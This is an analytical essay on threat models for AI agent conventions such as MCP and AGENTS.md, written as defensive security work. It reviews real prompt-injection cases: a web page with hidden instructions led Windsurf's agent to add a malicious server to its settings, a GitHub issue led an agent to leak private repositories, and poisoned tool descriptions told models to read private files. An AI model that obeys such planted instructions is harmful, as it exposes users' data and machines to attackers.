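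Researchers at the security company OX Security found roughly this arrangement in GPT Researcher, an open-source research tool. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, they first suspected a component from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, but then traced the behaviour to MCP's own code.

### The case against the SDKs

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that the main fault lies in the SDKs, not in the products built on them. The best evidence for this is how many teams made the same mistake. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes seventeen affected products, twelve of which have CVE numbers (identifiers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). It also lists five similar flaws that other researchers had reported separately, including one in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's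 own debugging tool. If even people close to the project get this wrong, the SDK function is probably too easy to misuse.

The SDK also gives developers no warning. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the client receives an error, but only after the command has run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* proposes two small changes. Developers could write a list of permitted commands in advance and let users choose from it, or the SDK could require developers to switch on an option with "unsafe" in its name before running arbitrary commands.

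The second change would not stop an attack by itself. It would show developers the trust assumption as they wrote the relevant line of code, which a separate security page cannot do. But in OX's example the option accompanies an ordinary command, so tutorials would presumably include it everywhere, and developers would soon copy it without thinking.

### The case for leaving them alone

Anthropic declined to change the design, called the behaviour "expected" and left input checks to developers. Its exact reasoning about the SDKs is unclear, because the one statement ITPro quotes concerns a "file change" that the user can approve or deny, which fits OX Security's separate findings about code editors better than the SDKs. OX reports that Anthropic also regards the way stdio runs commands as a secure default.

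Anthropic still has a good case for its position. The function exists to start programs, as similar functions do in most programming languages. If a website passes a stranger's text to Python's own function for running programs, people blame the website. Developers also write MCP servers in many languages and start them in many ways, so an SDK cannot easily tell a server from a harmful program before running it. LangChain took much the same view and, according to bdtechtalks in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, holds application developers responsible for checking their own inputs.

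A filter in the SDK might not have worked either. Flowise is one of the affected products, and its developers already knew about the risk. They permitted only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX still got past these controls in one step by placing its own command among the arguments of a permitted one. A built-in list of permitted programs, which OX has also suggested, would have the same weakness unless it restricted the arguments too. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub's installation was an exception in OX's tests, so developers can apparently build safely on the existing design.

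Anthropic seems right that the bugs are in the products, and OX seems right that the SDKs made those bugs likely. A compulsory threat model would not have settled whether to fix the problem in the products or the SDKs, but it should have led someone to write down that anyone who can choose the command can control the machine.

### What the numbers count

OX's headline figures are 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The first, a total for the affected packages, overstates the number of vulnerable machines because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and a product that always starts the same server is not exposed. OX's main post gives no method for the second figure. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* gives that figure as "200K+" instead of "up to 200,000", and the text under its headline gives 50 million downloads, not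 150 million.

The smaller numbers are more informative. OX used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find more than 915 publicly accessible copies of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool designed for local use. The researchers ran commands on six live services. They also tried to add a test entry to eleven MCP registries, the directories where people find servers to install, and succeeded with nine.

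OX sells software that detects this kind of flaw, so it has a commercial reason to make the problem sound large. Several vendors did confirm individual flaws by patching them, though fewer than some coverage suggested. SecurityWeek reported more than ten patched vulnerabilities, but OX's table marked only three of its ten entries as patched.

### MCP's trust statement

Little changed in the SDKs. Anthropic updated its security guidance to advise developers to use stdio adapters with caution, and The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that the reference implementation still behaved the same way. Some product makers did more. LiteLLM released a fixed version, and Upsonic added a warning.

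Model Context Protocol now publishes a short statement of what its stdio transport does and does not protect. According to the statement, the client starts the server on the same machine, and both may run with the same privileges. A hostile server can therefore run any code once it is started, and a hostile client fully controls the server it starts. The SDK protects neither from the other, and the statement says the stdio transport "is not a sandbox", meaning that it does not limit what a program can reach.

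The statement also specifies which reports the project will accept from researchers. The maintainers treat a flaw as an ordinary bug if it only lets one side of a stdio connection crash or stall the other. They still want a security report if an attacker can reach the same code over a remote connection or escape from a sandbox. Anyone who runs a local server with reduced powers has to enforce that restriction themselves. The full policy, SECURITY.md in the specification's repository, contains the complete trust model and a list of behaviours the maintainers consider intentional.

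This is a useful piece of a threat model, but the published summary covers attacks between a client and a server. In the research website example, the client is honest and the danger comes from a third person, who chooses the command. A careful reader could work this out from the remark about hostile servers. Archestra, which sells software for running MCP servers, is more direct. Its *MCP STDIO Command Injection* warns that stdio "assumes one trusted caller" and that this stops being true once two users share a server.

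### Could developers have known?

The trust statement is undated and may well have been published after OX's report, so the affected developers cannot fairly be blamed for ignoring it. They did have some earlier warnings.

The oldest example with a firm date is from 22 July 2025, when Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed rules for "one-click" installation. Some applications let a user install a local server by clicking a link, and an attacker could hide a harmful command behind it. Delimarsky wrote that MCP's specification had no explicit rules about this. The proposal requires the application to show the exact command, warn the user and wait for approval. It also lists the remaining risks: users may approve a harmful command anyway, attackers may disguise one, and developers may build the controls badly.

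The proposal came almost six months before OX's report to LangFlow on 11 January 2026. But its defence does not suit LangFlow, because Delimarsky assumed that the person who clicks to approve a command is the one it would harm. On a shared website, the person entering the command may be the attacker, who will approve it.

MCP's general guidance is harder to date. MCP introduced its Security Best Practices page in June 2025, and the November changelog records an update to it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The copy labelled June already contains the consent rules that Delimarsky described as missing in July, so somebody must have edited it later without changing the label. The rules were probably on the page by November, but the labels do not prove it. This is a practical argument for dating each revision, since otherwise nobody can show what a developer could have read at the time.

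The November edition of Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) lists a harmful startup command in a client's configuration as the first of three attacks involving local servers. It also advises clients to warn users that a local server has the same privileges as the client. But the same page recommends stdio as a way for local servers to keep other programs out. This is good advice for a laptop, though a developer building a website could easily take it to mean that stdio is the safe choice everywhere.

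Other documents would have helped less. A Model Context Protocol guide for users warns that a local file server can do anything to files that the user could do, but a website developer might never open it. A short *Security Policy* for one of the protocol's code repositories explains how to report a flaw, but not who may choose the command.

So the assumption was partly written down before OX's report, but only for personal computers. A competent author could certainly have extended it to shared servers, because tricking a program into running an outsider's command is one of the oldest attacks in computing. The IETF's 2003 guidelines had also warned authors not to assume that software designed for a closed network would stay there, and the 915 public copies of LangFlow are an example of that mistake.

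A written threat model would probably not have changed the SDKs, since Anthropic kept the design after OX had explained the attack in detail. It might have changed some of the products. Bisheng, for example, required users to log in before adding a server, but let anyone register. A developer who had read that the command gives control of the machine might have noticed that this login kept nobody out. LangFlow is a less hopeful example, because a warning in a specification is easier to ignore than a bug report, and its maintainers took until 18 March to acknowledge the flaw that OX had reported to them directly in January.

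### An editor that rewrote its own settings

Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows how a hostile web page can turn prompt injection into control of a computer. The editor keeps its list of MCP servers in a settings file, and its agent could write to that file. OX describes the attack as follows:

1. A developer visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks harmless.
2. When Windsurf fetches the site, the site sends it different content, which contains hidden instructions.
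3. The agent follows them and adds a new local server to the settings file, without showing the developer the change.
4. Windsurf starts the new server at once, which runs the attacker's command.

OX calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the developer has to visit the site and copy the prompt. The developer does not have to approve anything after that. OX found related weaknesses in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. Those products ask for at least one approval before the agent changes the file, so their makers do not count the behaviour as a vulnerability. A developer who approves an edit without understanding it is only slightly better protected.

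The failed assumption was that only the user changes the settings. Delimarsky's proposal came close to addressing this by requiring consent before a client runs an installation command, but it covered links that a person clicks, and here the agent did the installing. A competent author would have seen the danger by 2026, because the agent reads text from strangers and can write files, including the settings file that determines which programs run. Listing that file as an asset would have made the danger fairly obvious.

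Writing the threat down would probably have helped here too. The fix is simple, because the editor can show each proposed change to the file and wait for approval, and competing products already did something similar. The mistake was in Windsurf's design, and MCP's messages worked as intended.

### Hostile issues, tool descriptions and project settings

An agent can do damage without running any code on the user's machine. *MCP Vulnerability Catalog*, by sammorrowdrums, summarises an attack through GitHub's MCP server that the security company Invariant Labs reported on 26 May 2025. GitHub lets anyone open an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public repository. An attacker opened one that contained hidden instructions. When the repository's owner asked an agent to review the open issues, the agent read the attacker's issue, collected information from the owner's private repositories, and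 published that information in a proposed change to the public repository. In the demonstration, the leak included the names of private repositories and personal plans.

The assumption here was that an agent allowed to read both public and private repositories would keep them apart. MCP had not yet published its Security Best Practices page, which still has no entry for instructions hidden in content an agent reads. The attack was foreseeable because people had been writing about prompt injection since 2022. A data-flow diagram, like the one W3C recommends, would have shown that text from strangers and private files reached the same model.

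A written warning might not have prevented the attack, because no known defence stops every prompt injection. The warning could still have led GitHub or its users to limit each session to one repository. The agent might have obeyed the attacker anyway, but it would have had nothing private to leak.

Tool descriptions create a similar problem between servers. When an application merges tools from several servers into one list, a hostile description from one server can change how the agent uses a trusted messaging tool from another. The catalogue also covers these attacks and links to an exploit that Invariant Labs demonstrated on WhatsApp. It recommends keeping untrusted servers in separate sessions, and notes that MCP itself does not isolate servers from each other.

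MCP's overview states half of the assumption when it warns about descriptions from untrusted servers. It leaves out the other half, which is that a trusted server remains safe when an untrusted one is connected beside it. Of the cases here, an early threat model could have influenced MCP itself most in this one, because its designers could have considered isolation before thousands of products depended on the merged tool list. They might still have rejected isolation, since combining tools from several servers is much of the reason for using MCP.

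Project settings can also carry an attack. *CVE-2025-59536* (Jerry, 2026) describes flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that the security company Check Point disclosed on 25 February 2026. Two let an attacker inject configuration and were rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity. Another, rated 5.3, let an attacker redirect the program's traffic and steal the user's API key, the secret code that identifies a customer to the model's provider.

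Editor makers answer reports of this kind by saying that users must actively trust their workspace, the folder open in the editor. The assumption is clear, but a competent author could have predicted that users would misunderstand it. Someone who downloads a stranger's project to see whether it is any good has not yet decided to trust it. Writing the assumption down helps only if the program also asks users whether they trust the folder before any setting takes effect.

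### Sorting the failures

| Failure | Had anybody written the assumption down? | Would writing it down have helped? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites that let users choose the stdio command | Partly, for one-click installation | Probably, for some products | Misunderstood assumption |
| Flowise's filter | Flowise already knew the risk | Probably not | Coding error |
| Letta and DocsGPT accepting hidden stdio requests | They had already left stdio out of their menus | Probably not | Coding error |
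| Windsurf changing its own settings | Only for installations started by a click | Probably | Design flaw in a product |
| GitHub issue that exposed private repositories | Not on MCP's best practices page | Perhaps, by limiting access | Design flaw in how the agent is used |
| Tool descriptions that affect other servers | Half of it, in MCP's overview | Perhaps, if early enough | Design flaw in the convention |
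| Hostile settings in Claude Code | Editor makers expect users to trust a workspace | Perhaps, with a prompt before settings load | Misunderstood assumption |

Letta and DocsGPT, two more products in OX's advisory, offered only remote connections in their menus, but their servers still accepted stdio if somebody edited the request. Hiding an option on the page and forgetting to refuse it on the server is an old mistake in web programming. Better MCP documentation probably wouldn't prevent it.

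OX's seventeen products give a rough idea of the proportions. Eleven passed users' commands to the SDK with no effective check, two had filters that OX bypassed, three accepted hidden requests, and the last was Windsurf. If all eleven teams had simply misunderstood the assumption, a clear statement of it could have helped eleven products, or twelve with Windsurf. The true number is probably lower, because some developers would not have read the statement and others would have ignored it.

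Hindsight makes it too easy to judge that the attacks were all foreseeable. The sample is also lopsided because it leaves out failures that were prevented. A developer who read Delimarsky's proposal in 2025 and removed the command box from a settings page would have produced no CVE or news story. Delimarsky mentions that Visual Studio Code and Cursor asked for consent before MCP required it, but OX lists a 2025 flaw in Cursor among those with the same root cause.

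## What would a useful threat model for an agent convention contain?

A useful threat model for an agent convention would have to cover hostile text from a genuine sender. Internet protocol designers normally assume an attacker who controls the network between two uncompromised computers, and securing the network does little against this kind of text.

Suppose a user's agent asks a weather server for tomorrow's forecast over TLS. The server's certificate is valid, and nobody else can read or change the reply. But the reply also contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to an unfamiliar address. An author who worked through the network attacks in RFC 3552, including eavesdropping, replay, forgery and alteration, could truthfully write that the connection resists them all.

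The server's operator may be honest too. If the weather service publishes reader comments, a reader could have written the instruction. TLS lets the agent check which server sent a message, but not who wrote each sentence in it.

The bigger difference is at the receiving end. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that anyone who controls some of the text a model reads can influence the agent without touching the application's code. An agent may therefore not be a sound endpoint even if it runs only genuine software. The Coalition for Secure AI makes a related criticism of older methods for assessing AI risk, which assume that every component follows predefined logic.

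### Earlier doubts at the IETF

Some IETF participants had already questioned whether protocol designers should assume sound endpoints. Farrell (2019) warned that without a broader threat model, the gap would grow between what people expected of some protocols and how they worked in practice. He was not sure the IETF could agree on one.

The following year he and Jari Arkko of Ericsson argued in *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) that the 2003 model was still valid but no longer enough. They wanted designers to consider endpoints that are compromised, malicious, or have different interests from their users. A weather app that sells its users' locations would be an example of the last.

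Their companion draft, *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model* (2020), suggests new wording. In its simplest version, designers would still assume their own endpoint is sound but try to limit the damage if the other parties are compromised or act against that endpoint's interests. The draft also suggests that every design should start by identifying the participants, their roles, and how much each should be able to learn and control. Arkko and Farrell revised the draft in February 2021, but the IETF has not added the wording to its guidance.

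The new wording would suit the designer of a calendar server, who would have to consider what happens if the agent, as the other party, stops acting for the user. The wording would be less useful to the agent's designer because it still assumes that one's own endpoint is sound, and the weakest part of that endpoint is a model that follows instructions from strangers.

Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, also questions that assumption. The draft concerns remote attestation, a technique for proving to another computer what software a device is running. Sardar objects that RFC 3552 treats the whole endpoint as trusted, whereas attestation trusts only parts of it and allows for an attacker who controls the rest. This is one person's unfinished draft, and it slightly overstates the problem, since RFC 3552 does mention limiting the damage from a compromised endpoint.

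Attestation would not stop the attack in the weather example. The device could prove that it runs the genuine agent, and that agent could still send off the calendar. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends attestation for MCP but acknowledges that the underlying hardware cannot protect against vulnerabilities in the code it runs.

Dividing the endpoint into trusted and untrusted parts is more useful. A designer can assume that hostile text may control the model, and rely on the application around it, which is ordinary code, to check permissions. This puts a trust boundary inside the agent. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws one there, between the MCP client and the model.

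### How STRIDE works

Huang and colleagues looked for threats with STRIDE, the checklist that W3C's guide also suggests. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg described it at Microsoft in 1999. Analysts consider its six kinds of threat for each component and data flow. For an agent that handles a company's email, they might include:

- **Spoofing:** a hostile server poses as the company's mail server.
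- **Tampering:** someone changes the description of the tool that sends mail.
- **Repudiation:** someone has the agent delete a contract and later denies it, and no log shows who asked.
- **Information disclosure:** the agent forwards a salary list to a stranger.
- **Denial of service:** a message sends the agent into an endless loop of paid requests.
- **Elevation of privilege:** a trainee gets the agent to use the director's access rights.

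The method makes analysts look at dull parts of a system that they might otherwise skip, but it does not handle prompt injection very well. Huang and colleagues class prompt injection as tampering, while Shen and colleagues class it as information disclosure. Neither category quite fits, because the attacker's email can arrive unaltered, and the agent might delete files instead of leaking them. The poor fit matters little as long as the analyst records the threat somewhere, but it makes totals for each category fairly meaningless.

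### Four analyses of MCP

Four published analyses, including the 2025 survey by Gaire and colleagues, report threats to MCP found using different methods.

| Analysis | Method | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaire and colleagues, 2025 | Organises existing research | Security and safety around MCP | Several types of attacker, with the main trust boundary at the host |
| Coalition for Secure AI, January 2026 | Practitioners' classification, with examples from reported incidents | Versions of MCP up to November 2025, in three deployment patterns | Twelve categories and "nearly forty" threats, with suggested controls |
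| Shen and colleagues, March 2026 | Examines each part of the protocol, compares the results with existing lists, and drops threats without evidence of a working attack | User interaction, client, protocol and server | 38 threats in five groups, according to the type of remedy |
| Huang and colleagues, May 2026 | STRIDE, severity scores, and tests of real products | Six components, including the model and the login server | 57 threats; 5 of 28 tests ended in a fully successful attack |

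The totals depend mostly on how finely each team divided its threats. The Coalition's three tiers add up to only 34 threats, and it considers seven of them specific to MCP. Huang and colleagues reach 57 partly by including model theft and poisoned training data, which would be risks even without MCP.

All three numbered lists include false identities, poisoned tool descriptions, hostile instructions in documents, excessive permissions, command injection, access to files outside the permitted folder, exhausted resources and missing logs. An author could reasonably start with these eight.

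This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists are not independent. Huang and colleagues took some of their threats and severity ratings from the security company Adversa AI's list of 25 MCP vulnerabilities. Shen and colleagues cite the same list, and one of the leaders of the Coalition's project came from Adversa AI.

Shen and colleagues and the Coalition list approval fatigue, in which users see so many approval requests that they stop reading them, while Huang and colleagues assume that users behave this way but do not count it as a threat. Only Shen and colleagues have a separate entry for a compromised agent that passes hostile instructions to other agents, a threat that would matter a great deal for A2A.

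Shen and colleagues included only threats that somebody had carried out, in a laboratory or in real use. This rule keeps speculation out of a list for people who defend existing systems. It would be a bad rule for someone proposing a new feature, because nobody has had a chance to attack the feature yet.

They also checked five security tools against their list of 38 threats and concluded that the tools together cover at most 18, though the supporting table names only ten different threats. None of the tools covers approval fatigue or hostile instructions in outside data, so a company could run all five and still be exposed to the attack in the weather example.

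Huang and colleagues scored each threat with DREAD, which gives up to ten points each for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Prompt injection scored the full 50 and tool poisoning 46.5. They acknowledge that the scores are subjective, and some are hard to defend. Exposed configuration files that contain passwords and access tokens scored zero for damage and only 10 overall, although one of the team's own attacks steals the contents of such a file. A convention author who used these scores to decide which threats to leave out could easily omit a serious one.

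### Tests of seven clients

In November 2025 Huang and colleagues tried four attacks on seven products that connect to MCP servers. All four used poisoned tool descriptions. In the first, a tool supposedly added two numbers, but its description contained instructions for the model to read private files and include their contents as a "sidenote". The other descriptions were written to make the model record everything the user did, show a link with a hidden destination, or download and run a script.

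The products prevented the attack in 16 of the 28 tests and partly prevented it in seven. The other five attacks succeeded. The code editor Cursor failed all four of its tests. Cline, a coding assistant, failed one by running a remote script, but only when explicitly instructed to.

Huang and colleagues' results do not support their choice of Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure products. Claude Desktop had three safe results and one partial one, the same as Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, while Cline had three safe results and one complete failure. Some of the safe results also had little to do with security. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found the model could not create clickable links.

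In many of the safe results, the model refused the instruction and the client itself did nothing. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partly. Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their tests can't clearly separate the two. Cursor ran with several models, Langflow with Claude Opus 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three clients that used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly identical results.

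The tests are a year old, so current versions may do better or worse. They still show why a threat model should state whether a defence belongs to the application or the model. A user who switches to another model keeps the application's checks but may lose the protection of the old model's refusals.

### Which threats can a specification address?

How much a specification can do about a threat depends on where the threat arises:

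- **Messages between programs:** A specification can require a server to reject access tokens meant for another server, and a test can check that it does.
- **The application:** A specification can require an application to show every value it is about to send. In the tests, some products hid stolen data simply because the user had to scroll sideways to see it. Somebody has to examine each product to check a rule like this.
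- **The programmer's code:** A specification can warn about file paths that lead out of the permitted folder, but each programmer has to write the check correctly.
- **The model:** No specification can guarantee that a model ignores hostile instructions. It can tell developers to assume that the model will sometimes obey them, and to limit what happens next.
- **The organisation:** Employees may install servers without permission. A specification can do very little about this.

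Shen and colleagues' five groups are helpful here because each corresponds to a type of remedy. A protocol can probably help most with identity and supply chains, since its messages can carry signatures. Prompt injection needs separation inside the host, and data leaks need monitoring while the agent runs.

### Example: an instruction file in a repository

Suppose a developer downloads a stranger's project and asks a coding agent to run its tests. The agent reads the project's AGENTS.md file to find the right command. A filter that looks for instructions would not help, because the file is meant to contain them.

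The second column below covers a different danger, in which an outsider proposes a change to an established project's instruction file. It adapts a scenario from Shen and colleagues, in which a malicious file causes an agent to use weak encryption throughout a codebase.

| | A stranger's project | An outsider's change |
|---|---|---|
| **Assets** | The developer's private files and access keys | The project's code, and the data of everyone who uses it |
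| **Actors** | The project's author, and anyone else who can edit it | The outside contributor, and the maintainers who accept changes |
| **Trust boundary** | The point where the agent adds the file to the model's input | The point where a maintainer accepts the change |
| **Attack** | The file gives a test command that also sends the access keys to the attacker | The file recommends a weak encryption method for all new login code |
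| **Defence** | Run the command in a sandbox without access keys or a network connection, and ask before allowing more | Have a maintainer review every change to the file as if it were code |
| **Who must apply it** | The maker of the coding agent | The project's maintainers |
| **Residual risk** | Some tests need a network connection, and the developer may approve one without looking closely | The reviewer may not know that the method is weak |

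The sandbox would not prevent the weak encryption, because the developer wants the agent to write code. Reviewing changes would not protect someone who downloads a project whose only maintainer is the attacker. One line of advice such as "only use trusted files" would hide the fact that these threats need different defenses, and would let the agent's maker and the maintainers each assume the other was handling them.

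A threat model should list a hidden MCP configuration file in the project as a separate threat, as Huang and colleagues do, because the editor may act on the file before the model has read anything.

### Example: a tool that changes after approval

A user approves the tool `weather_current` on Monday. On Thursday the server sends a new description containing an instruction to include a private file in the next request. Under MCP, servers should announce changes to their tools, but a hostile server might not do so, and announcing the change would not make the new description safe.

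| | The description changes | The code behind the tool changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Assets** | Everything the agent can read | Everything the agent sends to the tool |
| **Actors** | The server's operator, or someone who has taken over the server | The same people |
| **Trust boundary** | The point where the application gives the description to the model | The point where the application sends a request to the server |
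| **Attack** | The new description tells the model to include a private file | The tool looks the same but starts copying every request to the attacker |
| **Defence** | Compare each tool with the version the user approved, and withhold it if they differ | Send the tool only the data it needs; for a local server, install a fixed version |
| **Who must apply it** | The maker of the host application | The maker of the host application, and whoever installs the server |
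| **Residual risk** | The first version may already be hostile, or the user may approve the change without reading it | A remote server can misuse whatever it receives, and the user may never find out |

Shen and colleagues write that MCP gives clients no way to verify that a tool's listing or code is unchanged since approval. They are right about code on a remote server. But the application can check the listing, because it receives the full text each time and can compare it with a saved copy of the version the user approved. This check would not require a new MCP message.

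Huang and colleagues recommend signatures on tool descriptions. These would help if an attacker took over the server without the operator's signing key. But if the operator is the attacker, they can sign the hostile description too. Comparing the description with the approved version would catch the change in both cases.

### From a defence to a rule and a test

The first defence in this table could become a binding rule such as "An application MUST NOT give the model a tool whose name, description or input schema differs from the version the user approved, until the user approves the new version." The rule specifies who must follow it, what they must not do and when the restriction ends. If it only required applications to handle changing tools carefully, nobody could tell whether a product had broken it.

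A test might go like this:

1. The tester connects the application to a test server that offers a tool for adding two numbers, and approves the tool.
2. The server adds a harmless sentence with an unusual code word to the tool's description.
3. The tester asks the application to add 12 and 12.
4. The application fails if the code word reaches the model before the tester has approved the new description.

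The last step is harder than it looks because the test server has access only to the application's requests, not to the model's input. Under MCP's current rules for conformance tests, an author could probably mark this rule as impossible to observe and leave it untested.

One solution is to replace the model with a small program that records its input. This works only if the application lets the tester choose the model. A test with a real model, like those that Huang and colleagues ran, shows whether the whole attack succeeds. But if the model refuses the instruction, the tester won't learn whether the application has a check of its own.

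The tester should also check that the application does not ask for approval again when nothing has changed. Even without repeated requests, someone with ten servers, each offering twenty tools whose descriptions change twice a year, would have to approve 400 changes a year, more than one a day. A company could reduce this work by having one person review changes for everybody. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly recommends lists of approved servers with documented reviews.

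The author should put the remaining risk next to the rule, because a developer who reads only the rule might think that a tool hasn't changed if its description hasn't.

### Four questions for a one-page convention

AGENTS.md is so simple that a full threat model could be several times longer than the convention. Arkko and Farrell had a similar concern about length when they proposed changes to RFC 3552. They wanted any additions to be short and easy to understand, because most IETF participants cannot spend huge amounts of time on security text.

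The authors of a one-page convention could cover the essentials by answering four questions:

1. Who can write or change the text that the agent reads?
2. What can that text make the agent do without anyone's approval?
3. Who has to prevent harm, and how?
4. What can still go wrong if they do?

The first question covers the actors and the trust boundary, and the second covers the assets and the attacks. The third covers the defences and assigns each one to somebody. The fourth covers the residual risk. For AGENTS.md, the answers might be:

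1. Anyone who can change the repository. If you downloaded it from a stranger, this includes the stranger.
2. This depends on your agent. Some agents can run commands, edit files and use your access keys.
3. Makers of agents should ask before running commands from the file, and should keep access keys out of reach. Maintainers should review changes to the file as carefully as changes to code.
4. You may approve a harmful command by mistake, or a reviewer may miss bad advice that looks reasonable.

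These answers would fit easily on the page. The second is the weakest, because the people who maintain AGENTS.md do not control the products that read it. The maker of each coding agent could give a much better answer by listing the actions its product will take on the file's instructions without asking the user.

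## What is the case against a requirement?

Agent conventions change so quickly that a threat model could be out of date on the day it is published. MCP had four dated versions between March 2025 and July 2026. The July 2026 version removed sessions, so a threat model written that spring about how attackers could steal an MCP session would not have applied to it.

This is probably the most serious objection to a requirement, and the July revision is a good test of it.

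### Which threats went, and which appeared

Alexander reports that, under the old version, MCP's Python SDK looked up a session by its ID alone, without checking that the sender had started it. Any other logged-in user who got the ID could take over the session. This attack no longer works on servers that have moved to the new version.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, servers can also no longer ask users for input except while processing a client's request.

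The revision created new openings too. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, listed several before the release for Akamai, which sells security for web applications. Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, did the same for Backslash Security. Most of this table comes from their lists:

| Feature of the July version | What could go wrong |
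|---|---|
| The model carries a "handle", such as a basket number, in place of a session | Somebody finds or guesses the handle and uses another person's basket |
| A server can pause a job and give the client a record of its progress to send back | The client changes the record, for example the amount of a payment |
| Clients attach metadata to each request | A server believes a client that describes itself as an authenticated administrator |
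| Headers name the operation, so gateways can route a request without reading it | The header names one operation and the request another, or a developer copies a password into a header |
| Results carry a label that tells shared caches whether they may store them | A server labels private results "public" |
| Servers can show interactive panels inside the application | A hostile panel imitates a login form |
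| Clients can start long-running tasks | An attacker starts many expensive tasks and disconnects |

The caching risk is on neither company's list, although it follows from one of the new fields.

Both companies sell protection against the problems they describe, and they overstate some of those problems. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP requires a server to reject a request whose headers don't match its contents. The Model Context Protocol changelog shows that long-running tasks already existed as an experimental feature. MCP has deprecated Roots, a feature for limiting which folders an agent uses, but it will keep working for at least a year, contrary to Pik's claim that it no longer exists. Roots is also just a list of folders that the client sends to the server, so a hostile server could presumably ignore it.

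They were right about the main threat, though. Pik's article appeared on 28 May, a week after the release candidate and two months before the final version, so a competent analyst had enough time to update a threat model.

### A one-page update

For the move from sessions to handles, the update could have looked like this:

| | Sessions | Handles |
|---|---|---|
| **Assets** | The user's stored data, such as a basket | The same |
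| **Actors** | Anyone who obtains the session ID | Anyone who can read the conversation, including other agents |
| **Trust boundary** | The point where the server accepts the session ID | The point where the server accepts the handle |
| **Attack** | Send somebody else's ID | Send somebody else's handle, or trick the model into using the attacker's |
| **Defence** | Check that the ID belongs to the caller | Check that the handle belongs to the caller |
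| **Residual risk** | Applications end sessions at different times, so an ID may last longer than the server's author expects | A server without logins cannot check who the caller is |

The asset and the defence are nearly the same for a handle as for a session ID. The actors differ most, because a handle appears in the conversation, while a session ID stayed in a header that the model never received.

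The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) wrote something similar. Their new "State Handle Hijacking" entry is under 300 words long. It describes the attack in four steps and suggests storing each user's data under a combination of user ID and handle. It also links to the old advice on sessions, which still matters because a client can use the old protocol with servers that have not moved to the new one.

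Even the old threat model would have remained mostly accurate for many servers. Alexander's proposal reports an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. In 90% of them, the server's own code never referred to a session ID, and only 2.5% used one to store application data. Companies' private servers may well rely on sessions more.

The speed objection works against a document that nobody can change, such as the security section of a final SEP, but it is much weaker against a page that maintainers update with each version.

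Some threats only become apparent once people use a protocol, which was part of Jones's complaint at W3C. Claise, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for Considering Operations and Management in IETF Specifications*, give the example of "flap damping" in internet routing, which made routers ignore routes that kept appearing and disappearing. It sometimes cut off networks that were working normally, and many operators left it disabled. Claise and colleagues concede that "little text written at design time would have changed the outcome". They ask authors to document only what they can reasonably foresee, which seems a sensible limit for threat models too.

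### Apache Magpie's living threat model

A "living" threat model is one that maintainers keep revising as the software changes and reports come in. Apache Magpie (2026) has an unusually thorough one. Magpie is a set of prompts and tools that open-source maintainers run through a coding agent to handle security reports, code reviews and releases. Its threat model applies to a single version of the code and lists 36 claimed security properties and 17 disclaimed ones.

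When somebody reports a flaw, a maintainer compares the report with these lists in a fixed order and stops at the first match. Three reports might go as follows:

- **A broken claim:** Magpie's GitLab tool follows a redirect and sends a login token to the wrong site. Magpie claims that this can't happen, so the report is valid, and the maintainers treat it as critical.
- **A disclaimed property:** `agent-guard`, which checks some of the agent's commands, fails to stop one that reads the user's private keys. Magpie disclaims this protection, so the maintainer can close a report against `agent-guard` as intended behaviour.
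- **A gap:** An AI reviewer reads files outside the folder it was given. The model neither claims nor disclaims this, so the report goes to the maintainers for a decision, and they have to revise the model.

New tools and changes to what runs outside the sandbox also trigger a revision. A similar rule for MCP could require another review whenever a proposal changes where servers keep data, which would have covered the removal of sessions.

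Magpie's maintainers tested a draft of the threat model on about 40 old issues, code changes and scanner alerts. Three of the draft's entries would have led them to dismiss problems they had fixed. One listed the project's development tools as unsupported, although a flaw in those tools had allowed files outside the sandbox to be read. After the maintainers narrowed all three entries, the model would no longer have led them to dismiss any problem they had fixed.

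The final result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the threat model had been adjusted to fit those same 40 items. The mistakes found along the way are better evidence. They show that a careful threat model can wrongly exclude real flaws, and that checking it against old reports is an easy way to find such errors.

Magpie's maintainers also have an easier job than a convention's maintainers would, because they control the code that their claims describe. MCP's maintainers would receive reports about thousands of products written by other people. They could still escalate whatever their threat model didn't cover, but many of those reports would end in an argument about who should fix the problem, as the report about stdio did.

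### Boilerplate

An author who only wants a document approved will write whatever meets the requirement. RFC 8342's statement that it has no security impact is one example, and the IETF may soon require a similar sentence.

The draft by Claise and colleagues would require an "Operational Considerations" section on how people will install, configure, monitor and repair a protocol. An author with nothing new to discuss MUST include a fixed sentence saying so, followed by a brief reason. The fixed sentence alone shows only that the author knew the rule, although Claise and colleagues think that including it with the reason would show readers that the author had given the matter due consideration.

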